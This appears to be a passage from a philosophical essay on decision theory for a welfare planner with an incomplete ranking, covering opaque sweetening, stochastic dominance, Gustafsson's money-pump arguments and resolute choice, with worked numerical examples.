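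Tarsney, Lederman and Spears call a principle of this kind Personal Good in *Share the Sugar* (2024). It applies to two lotteries under which each person is equally likely to exist. One lottery is better than the other if, for any given life, it gives every person at least as great a chance of a life at least that good, and for some life it gives somebody a greater chance. Tarsney and colleagues find the principle attractive but acknowledge that some egalitarians reject it. Concern for equality gives little reason to reject it here, since each policy has a 50% chance of producing B and a 50% chance of producing an equal allocation.

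The comparison depends on h, the chance of heads. "A if heads, B if tails" gives person 1 an expected 10h − 4 units more than "B if heads, C if tails", and person 2 an expected 6 − 10h units more. Both people's expected welfare is therefore higher under the first option if h is between 2/5 and 3/5. But the weaker principle applies only when h is exactly 1/2. With a 55% chance of heads, for example, "B if heads, C if tails" gives person 2 the better chance of getting 14, even though her expected welfare is lower.

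### Opaque sweetening

This conflict between considering the chances and considering the result of each toss comes from a puzzle about individual choice. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone with a gap between two items, who prefers neither even when one of them is slightly improved. In Bales and colleagues' account of the case, a coin toss determines which item goes into which of two opaque boxes, and a dollar is then added to one box. The chooser knows which box has the dollar but not which item it holds.

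With A and B as the items and half a unit of welfare per person as the sweetener, the boxes contain:

| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A = (10, 10) | B = (4, 14) |
| Sweetened | B+ = (4.5, 14.5) | A+ = (10.5, 10.5) |

A is unranked against B+, and B is unranked against A+, so whichever way the coin lands, the sweetened box does not hold a better allocation than the plain one. But the plain box offers chances of A and B, and the sweetened box offers the same chances of the improved versions, A+ and B+.

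Hare gives arguments on both sides. If the planner could look inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them, whatever it found, so it might defer to its better-informed self and take either. On the other hand, the extra half unit is a reason to take the sweetened box, and the planner knows of no reason to take the plain one. Hare also compares this choice with one where a single box contains either A or B, and the planner can take it with or without the sweetener. There it clearly ought to take the sweetener, and the chances are the same in both cases.

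Hare cautiously favours prospectism, which permits an action if it has the highest expected utility under at least one complete ranking compatible with the agent's preferences. Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, gives a short proof that prospectism forbids choosing the plain box. Every such ranking places A+ above A and B+ above B, so the sweetened box has higher expected utility however the ranking orders A and B. For the planner, the difference is half a unit at every admissible weight.

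The policies in the coin example have almost the same structure. A is C with two extra units for each person, so "A if heads, B if tails" corresponds to the sweetened box and "B if heads, C if tails" to the plain one. The only difference is that the sweetening improves one of the two allocations instead of both.

Bales and colleagues reject prospectism in favour of Competitiveness, a principle that permits an action if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. They object to prospectism on the grounds that the value of a sweetener may depend on what comes with it. In their example, a charity offers someone who has lost everything in a fire one of two boxes, each with a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. The boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of an extra suit, and one also contains a dollar. But only the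 box without the dollar offers a chance of getting the suit with the casual voucher, by far the best combination, so she should take that box. The example is a weaker objection for a planner whose welfare units add up, because an extra half unit for each person is worth the same with A as with B.

Their other objection is that prospectism applies to the two boxes only if the odds are exactly even. Suppose a die puts A in the sweetened box if it lands on six, and B there otherwise. Prospectism then permits either box, whereas with a single box the planner would still have to take the sweetener. In the planner's case, though, there is a good reason for the difference. Expected welfare is now (5.5, 13.83) with the sweetened box and (9, 10.67) with the plain one, so the planner again has to weigh person 2's gain from the sweetened box against person 1's loss.

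### The case for stochastic dominance

Bader (2017) argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* that stochastic dominance should settle these cases even when some outcomes are not comparable. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the same view in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. By their definition, one gamble is preferred to another if, for every possible outcome X, the first is at least as likely as the second to produce something at least as preferred as X, and for some X it is more likely.

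The argument begins with a choice between two gambles on a fair coin, where all the outcomes are comparable. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but anybody who likes money should choose it, because it gives equal chances of $4 and $2, while the second gives equal chances of $3 and $1.

The definition also applies to policies that depend on the planner's coin. "A if heads, B if tails" has a 50% chance of producing an allocation at least as good as A, while "B if heads, C if tails" has none. The two policies are equally likely to produce something at least as good as B, and likewise for C. Stochastic dominance therefore ranks "A if heads, B if tails" higher.

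The opposing principle, which Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality, is close to Competitiveness. Under it, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if the first is certain not to produce an outcome the agent prefers to the second's. One argument for it is that the agent may defer to its fully informed self, who would have no such preference. Francis and Gustafsson reply that this deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one bet produces A+ on heads and A on tails, and another does the reverse. A fully informed agent would certainly prefer one of the bets, but before the toss the agent should be indifferent.

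Another argument is that gambles matter only for their final outcomes, so there is no reason to insist on a gamble that cannot produce a preferred outcome. Francis and Gustafsson agree that final outcomes matter, but they look at the reasons for preferring each outcome. They imagine a choice between two gambles on becoming a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. If one gamble adds a dollar to the salary of either career, neither gamble is better overall for fulfilment, but the one with the extra dollar is better for money.

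If each person's welfare counts as a separate consideration, the planner's coin works in much the same way. For person 1, the plan "A if heads, B if tails" is six units better than "B if heads, C if tails" if the coin lands heads, and four units worse if it lands tails. For person 2, the first plan is four units worse after heads and six units better after tails. The first plan is better overall for both people, although their interests conflict whichever way the coin lands.

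Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that an agent should not care which side of a fair coin produces which outcome. They call this attitude coin-flip indifference. They assume that it holds when one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, since the two are then fully comparable. Let D = (2, 2), which is worse for both people than A or B. The planner should be coin-flip indifferent between A and D, and between B and D. To extend this to A and B, consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

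| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | D |
| G2 | D | B | A |
| G3 | B | D | A |
| G4 | B | A | D |

G1 and G2 both produce B in state 2 and differ only in where A and D occur. By the Sure-Thing Principle, which sets aside states where two gambles have the same outcome, the planner should be indifferent between them. The same reasoning applies to G2 and G3, which exchange B and D, and to G3 and G4, which exchange A and D. By transitivity, the planner is indifferent between G1 and G4. Both produce D in state 3, so the planner must be indifferent to which of the other two states produces A and which produces B.

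This is enough to compare the planner's policies. "A if heads, B if tails" is as good as "B if heads, A if tails". That second policy is better than "B if heads, C if tails", because both give B on heads, and A is better than C on tails. So "A if heads, B if tails" is better than "B if heads, C if tails".

A planner can reject this argument by giving up one of its assumptions. Some decision theorists reject the Sure-Thing Principle, though Francis and Gustafsson think there are independent reasons to keep it. But a planner that calculates an expected total at each weight doesn't need the argument, because the expected total of "A if heads, B if tails" is one unit higher at every weight. The argument matters more for a planner that uses its weights only to compare final allocations.

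Doody's objection to prospectism also applies to stochastic dominance. He points out that prospectism can require an agent to choose an option that cannot turn out better than the alternative and might turn out worse. The planner's allocations can produce such a case. Let C+ = (8.5, 8.5), and suppose there are three equally likely states:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
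| Unsweetened | A | B | C |
| Sweetened | C+ | A+ | B+ |

The unsweetened policy produces a better allocation than the sweetened policy in state 1, and the two policies' allocations are unranked in the other two states. But the sweetened policy offers improved versions of A, B and C with the same probabilities, so stochastic dominance requires the planner to choose it. Doody finds it implausible that someone could be irrational for choosing an option that is never worse and might be better.

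Francis and Gustafsson reply that the reasons behind this objection would also support *preferring* the option that is never worse and sometimes better. That rule leads to a cycle. Without the sweeteners, one policy produces A, B and C in states 1, 2 and 3, another produces C, A and B, and a third produces B, C and A. The rule ranks ABC above CAB because it gives A rather than C in state 1. It ranks CAB above BCA for the same reason in state 2, and BCA above ABC for the same reason in state 3. Yet all three policies have the same chances of the same allocations. Doody accepts only the permission, not this stronger rule, so the cycle counts against him only if his reasons support both.

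### Where expected welfare goes further

Comparing expected welfare also ranks policies that stochastic dominance leaves unranked. Suppose a fair coin decides between B = (4, 14) and its mirror image, (14, 4). Each person's expected welfare is 9, so the gamble ranks above C = (8, 8) by expected welfare. But both possible allocations are unranked against C, and stochastic dominance does not rank the gamble above C because each person has a one-in-two chance of getting only 4.

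Ranking this gamble above C violates Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than a possible outcome of the other. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman considers Mira, who cannot rank what she has against gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks, or against gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. A fair coin toss between these trades has an expected gain of one marble and one matchstick. Lederman thinks it would be bizarre for Mira to prefer the toss to what she has when she prefers neither result, but shows that plausible assumptions require it.

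His argument starts with a roll of a four-sided die. One side gains Mira four matchsticks, another loses her four matchsticks, and the other two do the same with marbles. If she values each item linearly and is neutral about risk, the roll is worth nothing to her. Adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the one that loses marbles, makes the roll worth more than nothing. Two of its results now gain four marbles and lose an average of two matchsticks, while the other two gain four matchsticks and lose an average of two marbles. Replacing each pair with its average gives the original coin toss, so she should prefer the toss to what she has.

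Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They describe a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days' holiday, and a fifty-fifty gamble between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both linearly should prefer the certain package, even if they can't rank it against either result of the gamble. A planner's range of weights can explain this kind of preference. The gamble between (4, 14) and (14, 4) has an expected total of 9 at every weight, while C has 8. At each weight, at least one of the gamble's allocations has a higher total than C, but neither has a higher total at every weight.

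Tarsney and colleagues use Negative Dominance to argue against incomplete rankings. They imagine that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, even if the artist's life improves slightly. In one lottery, one person gets the artist's life and the other gets the banker's, and a coin flip determines who gets which. In a second lottery, both people get the improved artist's life on heads and the banker's life on tails. Each person has better chances in the second lottery, so by Personal Good it is better. But each of its outcomes seems unranked against each outcome of the first, so by Negative Dominance it is not better. Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, especially one who sees incompleteness as indeterminacy between complete rankings.

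Their conflict does not arise for the planner's two people, because each person's own welfare levels are always comparable. If Personal Good ranks one lottery above another, we can match each outcome of the worse lottery with an equally likely outcome of the better one that is at least as good for person 1. Person 2's average welfare is at least as high in the better lottery, so in at least one matched pair the better lottery's outcome is at least as good for both people. In the coin example, C and A form such a pair. The planner can therefore reject "B if heads, C if tails" without giving up Negative Dominance.

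Accepting stochastic dominance does not by itself prevent the loss, because the principle applies to policies compared before the coin toss. If the planner waits until the coin has landed, no uncertainty remains. After heads it chooses between A and B, and maximality permits B; after tails it chooses between B and C, and maximality permits C.

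## The money-pump argument that a rational ranking has no gaps

The planner can drift from A = (10, 10) to C = (8, 8), but nothing so far forces it to accept the exchanges that lead there. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that being free to refuse does not make incomplete preferences rational. In his decision problem, an agent with gaps in its preferences foresees every offer and plans accordingly, but still has to pay for something it could have kept for free.

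The best-known money pumps work against cyclic preferences and don't require gaps in the ranking. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example in 1955. In Gustafsson's version, a job candidate will give up prestige for a large increase in pay but not for a small one. A dean charges her $20 for each of three contract exchanges, which return her to her original post $60 poorer.

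The candidate wants each exchange when the dean offers it. The planner's ranking has no cycle, and because it has a gap between A and B = (4, 14), the planner has no reason to exchange one for the other and no reason to refuse. An argument against gaps must therefore explain why the planner would be *required* to accept a loss.

Gustafsson wants to show that rational preferences satisfy expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by their average utility. He derives the theory from the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. His arguments for the last three all rely on completeness, which he defends without relying on any of them.

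### A pump the planner can walk away from

The simplest money pump for an agent whose ranking has gaps involves two choice nodes. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Ruth Chang (1997). A souring of an option is the same option except that it is certainly worse in some way the agent cares about. Let A−, a souring of A, be (9, 9), which gives each person one unit less than A.

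| Node | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A = (10, 10), or go to node 2 |
| 2 | Take A− = (9, 9), or take B = (4, 14) |

An exploiter would make two offers: B in exchange for A, then A− in exchange for B. B has a higher total than A− when w, the weight on person 1, is below 1/2, and a lower total when w is above 1/2. The two are therefore unranked, and the planner may take either at node 2. If it goes to node 2 and takes A−, each person has one unit less than if the planner had kept A.

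The planner could reach A− in several ways. A myopic planner treats each choice as if it were the last, and might accept both exchanges. A naive planner picks an acceptable plan without asking whether it will stick to it, so it could set out to get B and then take A− instead at node 2.

Neither mistake would show much about gaps, because a planner with foresight can avoid it. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational. An agent that knows the sequence can use backward induction, predicting what it would choose at the last nodes and using those predictions when choosing earlier. But backward induction doesn't give the planner a definite prediction here, because either choice at node 2 would be permissible.

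A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but the agent could also rationally refuse at some step. Gustafsson, who introduced this distinction with Nicolas Espinoza in 2010, at first treats the Single-Souring Money Pump as non-forcing. That makes it a poor scheme for an exploiter, because the planner might accept B and then refuse A−. The exploiter would then have only swapped B for A, which the exploiter may not want and which isn't against the planner's interest.

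Gustafsson also notes that an agent may be able to escape a non-forcing pump by adopting an additional rule of choice that doesn't conflict with any of its preferences. A forcing pump would be much harder to escape in this way.

Adding a second souring does not make the pump forcing. The Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson traces to Peter Hammond (1988), uses B− = (3.5, 13.5), which gives each person half a unit less than B. The planner first chooses between two nodes, one offering A− or B and the other offering A or B−. At either node, it may take the soured allocation, whose unsoured version was available at the other node. But it may also take the unsoured allocation, A or B, and then the exploiter again gains nothing except a swap.

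### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's forcing pump takes advantage of an agent's caution about its own later choices. A cautious planner would keep A rather than enter the Single-Souring Money Pump, because going to node 2 might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything better than A.

He turns this reasoning into a rule called precautionary backward induction. An outcome counts as allowed for a branch if the agent can reach it from there without any irrational choice. It is irrational to take one branch instead of another if both of these conditions hold:

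- Some allowed outcome of the branch taken is worse than some allowed outcome of the other branch.
- No allowed outcome of the other branch is worse than any allowed outcome of the branch taken.

This rule protects the planner from the Single-Souring Money Pump but not from the Dual-Souring Money Pump, where each branch has a possible loss. In the Precaution Money Pump, following the rule leaves each person one unit of welfare worse off. The planner starts with A and can keep it by refusing every offer. A−− is a souring of A−. Here A−− is (8, 8), the same allocation as C.

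| Node | Accept the offer | Refuse the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− = (9, 9) | go to node 2 |
| 2 | A−− = (8, 8) | go to node 3 |
| 3 | B = (4, 14) | go to node 4 |
| 4 | B− = (3.5, 13.5) | keep A = (10, 10) |

The planner works backwards from the last node:

- **Node 4.** The total for B− is 13.5 − 10w, which runs from 10.17 at w = 1/3 down to 6.83 at w = 2/3. A's total is always 10, so the two are unranked, and the planner might end up with either.
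- **Node 3.** Accepting gives B for certain. Refusing might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and cannot lead to anything better than B. The planner must accept B.
- **Node 2.** Since the planner would accept B at node 3, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B. B is unranked against (8, 8), so the planner might end up with either.
- **Node 1.** Accepting gives A− for certain. Refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and otherwise leads to B, which is not better than A−. The planner must accept A−.

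The planner takes (9, 9) at once, although it could have kept (10, 10) by refusing all four offers. It doesn't prefer (9, 9) to (10, 10), but it gives up one unit of each person's welfare to avoid a series of choices that it doesn't trust itself to make well.

The loss can be large. If the relevant preferences stay the same despite small differences in money, Gustafsson can extend the scheme backwards. The agent then chooses between paying the exploiter a large sum to go away and facing a long sequence of such pumps with gradually smaller payments.

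Backward induction is controversial. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object to its assumption that an agent would choose rationally, and trust its future rationality, even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. An agent that has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that it will choose rationally next. This objection does not affect decision problems in which every choice that backward induction allows ends the sequence. The Precaution Money Pump isn't such a problem, because at node 2 backward induction also allows the planner to refuse and go to node 3.

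Gustafsson avoids the objection by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without irrational choices. He then shows by contradiction that it can't reach any node after the first in this way:

1. Suppose the planner could reach nodes 2, 3 and 4 without an irrational choice. It might then take B− at node 4, so refusing B at node 3 would be irrational. But it can reach node 4 only by refusing B, which contradicts the assumption.
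2. Suppose it could reach nodes 2 and 3. By step 1, refusing B at node 3 would be irrational, so it would take B there. At node 2 it might then take either A−− or continue to B. Because of the possible loss, refusing A− at node 1 would be irrational, which again contradicts the assumption.
3. Suppose it could reach only node 2. Refusing A−− there would then be irrational, so the planner would take it. Refusing A− at node 1 would amount to choosing (8, 8) over (9, 9), which is also irrational.

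The planner therefore has to accept (9, 9) at node 1. This follows without any assumption about how the planner would behave after an irrational choice.

### What counts as a gap, and what counts as a loss

The pump works against every incomplete ranking only if each gap remains under some slight worsening, or souring, of either option. Gustafsson begins by assuming only that at least one of the two options has a souring that leaves the gap in place, and he treats this as part of what he means by a gap. Without it, he could not find any practical difference between gaps and ties. If an agent's preferences satisfied expected utility theory and we relabelled all its ties as gaps, a money pump would work no better against it than before.

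There could be a gap that closes when either option is soured even slightly. Gustafsson replies that we can treat the two options in such a gap as tied, because his later argument for transitivity requires only that a souring always breaks a tie.

The pump sours both A and B, so Gustafsson also assumes that if a gap survives a souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how to compare the options, and that this perplexity should be symmetrical. One possible exception is a gap between existing and never existing, since it isn't clear how anyone could make never existing slightly worse. He sets this case aside by limiting his theory to options whose outcomes could result from decisions the agent might face.

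The planner's ranking satisfies both assumptions. When two allocations are unranked, each has the higher total at some admissible weight, so either can get slightly worse and still have the higher total at that weight. The symmetry assumption is more demanding for someone who judges each pair directly, without weights.

The argument also needs premises about when a loss is irrational. According to the Principle of Unexploitability, an agent that knows the decision problem it faces must not pay for something it could have kept for free. A related premise, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, covers cases where the agent didn't own the better option at the start. If an agent knowingly gives up an option for a further choice and then takes a soured (worse) version of that option, the sequence of choices as a whole is irrational.

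The argument depends little on whether anyone is trying to exploit a ministry, or on whether the loss is in money or welfare. Gustafsson holds that money has no special connection with rationality, so it is not irrational to lose money one doesn't care about. The problem is that the agent ends up with less of something it does care about. Nor do the offers have to come from an exploiter, since a legislature could produce the same four nodes in the planner's case by voting on a series of proposals.

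Another objection is that A less a payment (A−) may be a different outcome when the agent could have kept A for free. Someone might prefer B to "A−, when I could have kept A", but prefer A− to B in other circumstances. By describing outcomes finely enough, an agent could deny that it ever chose against its preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that if there were no limit on such descriptions, any sequence of choices would be compatible with any requirement on preferences. It proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and it holds that the mere fact that A was available earlier is no reason to distinguish A− in that case from A− in any other.

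The reply is convincing in the planner's case because an allocation consists only of the welfare each person gets, so (9, 9) is the same allocation whether or not (10, 10) was once available. If people resent the missed opportunity, their resentment lowers their welfare, and the welfare numbers should already include that loss.

### Which of the choices was the mistake

The argument now depends on precautionary backward induction, or on another principle that gives the same advice. Gustafsson regards the argument from possible losses as slightly less conclusive than a longer argument for a narrower principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Under this principle, an agent should not give up an option to face a choice between a soured version of it and something that isn't better than the soured version. This is enough to settle the choices at nodes 1 and 3 of the Precaution Money Pump.

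The derivation uses the Single-Souring Money Pump, where going to node 2 means giving up A for a choice between A− and B:

1. Suppose the planner goes to node 2 and takes (9, 9). By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the sequence is irrational.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. This is the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
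3. Taking (9, 9) at node 2 was not irrational, because the only alternative there was B, which is not better. This step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which says that the rational status of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node.
4. Going to node 2 must therefore have been irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. This is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence. It follows that going to node 2 is irrational even if the planner then takes B.

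Wlodek Rabinowicz (2012) challenged Rational Decomposition with the example of an agent who is undecided between two complete rankings. One ranks B above A and A above A−, and the other ranks A above A− and A− above B. The planner's weights of 1/3 and 2/3 produce these rankings. Exchanging A for B seems acceptable because the first ranking places B above A, and exchanging B for A− seems acceptable because the second places A− above B. But both rankings place A above A−, so making both exchanges is unacceptable. If this is right, a sequence of choices can be irrational even though each choice in it is rational.

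Gustafsson replies that Rabinowicz's agent chooses myopically, since it accepts B without considering what it will do next. Rabinowicz suggested making the agent highly but mistakenly confident that it would keep B. In the running example, if the planner thinks it has only a 10% chance of taking (9, 9) at node 2, going there gives expected welfare of (4.5, 13.5). At w = 1/3 the total is 10.5, higher than A's 10. The planner is no longer choosing myopically, and going to node 2 still seems reasonable.

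Gustafsson answers the amended example with his main argument for Rational Decomposition. An agent acts at particular moments, so a rule that forbids a sequence without forbidding any belief, preference or choice during it never requires the agent to do anything differently. If the rule does forbid the final choice, which would complete the sequence, then that choice is irrational. The example then conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability and is no longer a counterexample to Rational Decomposition.

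*Choosing how to choose* gives some support to Rabinowicz's side. It examines how agents with a range of probabilities, rather than a range of weights, should pick among the options that maximality permits. Under certain conditions, including precise beliefs about which decision problem the agent will face, maximality itself rules out picking at random as a general strategy. A defender of maximality can say that the agent should coordinate its picks, and that the value of coordination is a reason against a strategy but not against any single option.

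This result makes it plausible that each of the planner's exchanges could be acceptable even though the way it made them was not. It doesn't fully answer the point about guidance, because an agent also has to adopt a strategy at some moment, and failing to do so could be the irrational act. But then the planner's mistake would be leaving its choices uncoordinated, whereas Gustafsson's derivation requires the mistake to be going to node 2.

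Regret seems to support his diagnosis. A planner that ends up with (9, 9) has reason to regret giving up A at node 1, but not its choice at node 2, where it turned down only B. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden argued in 1987 that agents can avoid money pumps by not paying for things they would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson objects that this gives no guidance at node 2, since the agent knows it would regret only the earlier choice.

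One can instead blame the choice at node 2, by assuming that the planner had a sensible reason for giving up A. The only such reason would be to get B, so the planner should now take B. Gustafsson calls this forward induction and rejects it as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy. In a game, assuming that another player's past moves were rational may help to predict that player's next move. But at node 2 the planner has nothing left to predict, and it cannot get A back.

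*Decision-Tree Separability* is the premise that excludes forward induction. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that the related argument against cyclic preferences treats agents as if they had no memory. Strictly, the planner can remember A under this principle, but A no longer bears on what is rational. Advocates of resolute choice reject the claim that A is irrelevant.

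### Going to node 2 and choosing well there

The most natural response to the pump is that the planner can refuse (8, 8) and every other soured allocation, since its ranking doesn't require it to accept them. It can refuse the first two offers and accept B, or refuse all four and keep A. On this view, it has no reason to give up one unit per person to avoid a mistake that it is free not to make.

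Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule at a later node. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, for instance, the planner might be sure that it would follow a rule of taking B at node 2. It then seems to need no precaution at node 1.

He replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes it will choose, so the premises should be just as plausible when the agent is certain of taking B. He also argues that the objection gets its appeal from a different idea, that an agent certain of following such a rule would be irrational to break it. That idea would block the derivation, but only by contradicting Decision-Tree Separability.

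The reply about beliefs is less persuasive than it first appears. According to Future-Choice Independence, what the planner will *in fact* choose cannot affect whether going to node 2 is rational. Gustafsson accepts that what the planner *believes* it will choose may affect this, and backward induction would make no sense otherwise. Suppose the planner has excellent evidence that it will take B, and then unexpectedly takes (9, 9). The derivation implies that going to node 2 was irrational even on that evidence. It seems more natural to say that the planner made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be false. If that is right, either Rational Decomposition fails or the surprising choice at node 2 was the mistake, contrary to Decision-Tree Separability.

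Future-Choice Independence itself is harder to deny. Without it, whether a planner was rational to give up A could depend on what it did afterwards, even if its evidence was the same. Gustafsson held such a view in 2016, when he wrote that going to node 2 would be permissible if the agent then took B and irrational if it took A−. He now rejects it because the rationality of a choice should depend on the world at the time of the choice, and perhaps earlier, but not on later events.

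A further objection to precautionary backward induction is that it treats gaps like ties. Its appeal comes from the claim that refusing A− at node 1 has a possible downside and no upside. That would be correct if B and A− were tied, because refusing could then lead only to something as good as A− or worse. But the planner hasn't judged them equally good. Getting B instead of (9, 9) gives person 2 five more units and person 1 five fewer, which is an improvement at any weight below 1/2. Refusing therefore has a possible upside, though not at every admissible weight.

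Assigning probabilities to the planner's later choices shows how much this matters. Suppose it compares branches by expected welfare, again requiring a total at least as high under every admissible weight. The rule of precaution then gives the right answer only when the bad choice is likely enough:

| Decision | Planner must avoid the further choice if the chance of later taking | is at least |
|---|---|---|
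| Single-Souring pump, node 1 | (9, 9) instead of B | 40% |
| Precaution pump, node 3 | (3.5, 13.5) instead of A | 84% |
| Precaution pump, node 1 | (8, 8) instead of B | 62.5% |

For the last row, for example, suppose the planner takes (8, 8) at node 2 with probability q and otherwise gets B. At w = 1/3, the expected total from refusing A− is 8q + 10.67(1 − q), which is above 9 whenever q is below 62.5%. At w = 2/3, it is always below 9. So if q is below 62.5%, the planner cannot rank refusing against accepting and may do either.

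Even a planner that expected to toss a coin at every later node would not have to accept (9, 9). If it refused, it would have a one-in-two chance of (8, 8), a one-in-four chance of B, and a one-in-eight chance each of A and B−. The expected welfare is about (6.7, 10.4), with totals from 7.9 to 9.2, so it is unranked against (9, 9). With these numbers, the pump forces a planner to accept (9, 9) only if the planner treats a possible loss as decisive, however unlikely.

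An exploiter could respond by asking for less, making the first offer (9.9, 9.9) instead of (9, 9) and leaving the other offers unchanged. A planner that would get B at node 3 but take (8, 8) half the time at node 2 then expects a total of at most 9.33 from refusing, so it has to accept the offer and lose a tenth of a unit per person. The same is true whenever the chance of taking (8, 8) is about 29% or more. The pump is therefore a threat to a planner that leaves its later picks largely to chance.

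The money pump is no threat to a planner that is sure it would never take (8, 8) at node 2. Refusing the first offer then gives it at least the option of B. B's total at w = 1/3 is 10.67, so no soured version of A can be better than B at every admissible weight. A memory rule, for example, could provide this assurance by stopping the planner from taking (8, 8) after refusing (9, 9).

Using a single admissible weight throughout would also keep the planner from ending up with (9, 9). Backward induction leads it to B at any weight below 2/5 and to A at any weight above 2/5. At exactly 2/5, A and B are tied and it may end up with either. Gustafsson could fairly answer that a planner that always uses one weight has a complete ranking, which is what he thinks rationality requires. The planner's defender has to show that the planner can choose as if it had a fixed weight during this one sequence,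 without coming to regard either A or B as better than the other.

### From a bad result to irrational preferences

Suppose the planner accepts the principles and takes (9, 9) at node 1. It might still argue that this was sensible. It would say that, given its doubts about nodes 2 and 4, it couldn't count on carrying out the plan that leads to A, so it didn't really give up something it could have kept.

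*Money-Pump Arguments* considers the same protest from an agent with cyclic preferences and agrees that the agent's first choice seems rational, given its preferences. The argument is against the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on its later self to follow the better plan. An agent without the cycle wouldn't have this problem. A similar reply can be made to the planner, since a planner with a fixed weight would have had no reason to fear its own later choices.

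A person with cyclic preferences will want to abandon the better plan at some node, because she prefers something else there. In the Precaution Money Pump, wherever the planner might abandon the plan that leads to A, the alternative is either worse than A or unranked against it. The planner's preferences therefore allow it to give up the plan but never give it a reason to. This makes it less clear that the gaps in the ranking are to blame, rather than the rule that lets the planner make any permissible choice at each node without regard to its earlier choices.

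Completeness may also seem to demand too much, since nobody can form an opinion about every possible pair of options. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compares them. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it has a procedure for computing any of them. Fixing the weight at 1/2 would give the planner such a procedure.

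This reply deals with the limits of memory and time, so it doesn't help someone like Sen's Ashraf, who has finished thinking about his two possible rescues and still cannot rank them. Ashraf could adopt a procedure that gave him an answer, but he would be doing so to avoid losses in other decisions, and would have no new reason to think one rescue better.

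## Resolute choice, and whether rejected options should still count

A planner might avoid drift without filling any gap in its ranking by choosing a final outcome at the start and sticking to it. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. It conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, under which a choice can't be irrational because of an earlier plan or an allocation the planner has already given up.

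### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

The route from A = (10, 10) through B = (4, 14) to C = (8, 8) has two choice nodes:

| Node | Options |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep A, or give it up and go to node 2 |
| 2 | Take B, or take C |

At node 1, the planner has a plan for each allocation. It may plan to get A or B, which are unranked, but not C, which is worse than A.

A naive planner doesn't ask whether it will carry out its plan, so it may give up A to get B. At node 2 it plans again from what is left, and because B and C are unranked, it may take C. It then has an allocation it would have refused to plan for.

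A sophisticated planner uses backward induction and treats its predicted later choices as fixed. It may go to node 2 if it is sure that it would take B there, but must keep A if it is sure that it would take C. If it thinks it would take C with probability q, going to node 2 gives person 1 an expected 4 + 4q and person 2 an expected 14 − 6q. The weighted total is highest when the weight on person 1 is 1/3, where it is 10.67 − 2.67q. This is above A's total of 10 only if q is below 25%, so the planner must keep A if q is 25% or more.

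A resolute planner chooses a whole plan at node 1 and carries it out because it chose that plan. If it gave up A to get B, it takes B.

| Way of choosing | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Naive | A, B or C |
| Sophisticated, correctly certain of taking B at node 2 | A or B |
| Sophisticated, with a chance of taking C below 25% | A, B or C |
| Sophisticated, with a chance of taking C of 25% or more | A |
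| Resolute | A or B |

A sophisticated planner may still end up with C, because it may accept a small risk of C. When the risk is larger, it avoids C but can no longer get B, even though nothing in its ranking counts against B.

### McClennen's case for resolve

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A sophisticated agent predicts its own future choices and plans around them. If it expects to abandon a good plan, it must settle for a worse one or give something up to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. A resolute agent can carry out the good plan without giving anything up to bind itself. McClennen's argument is pragmatic. The resolute agent does better by its own standards, so he sees no reason for it to accept a principle of rationality that forbids resolute choice.

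*How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2022) quotes a similar defence of commitment by David Gauthier. Gauthier accepts that someone who has committed herself to an action may find, when the time comes, that an alternative would make the rest of her life go better. He still thinks it rational for her to make the commitment and to consider only actions compatible with it, provided she expects her life to go better than if she had made no commitment.

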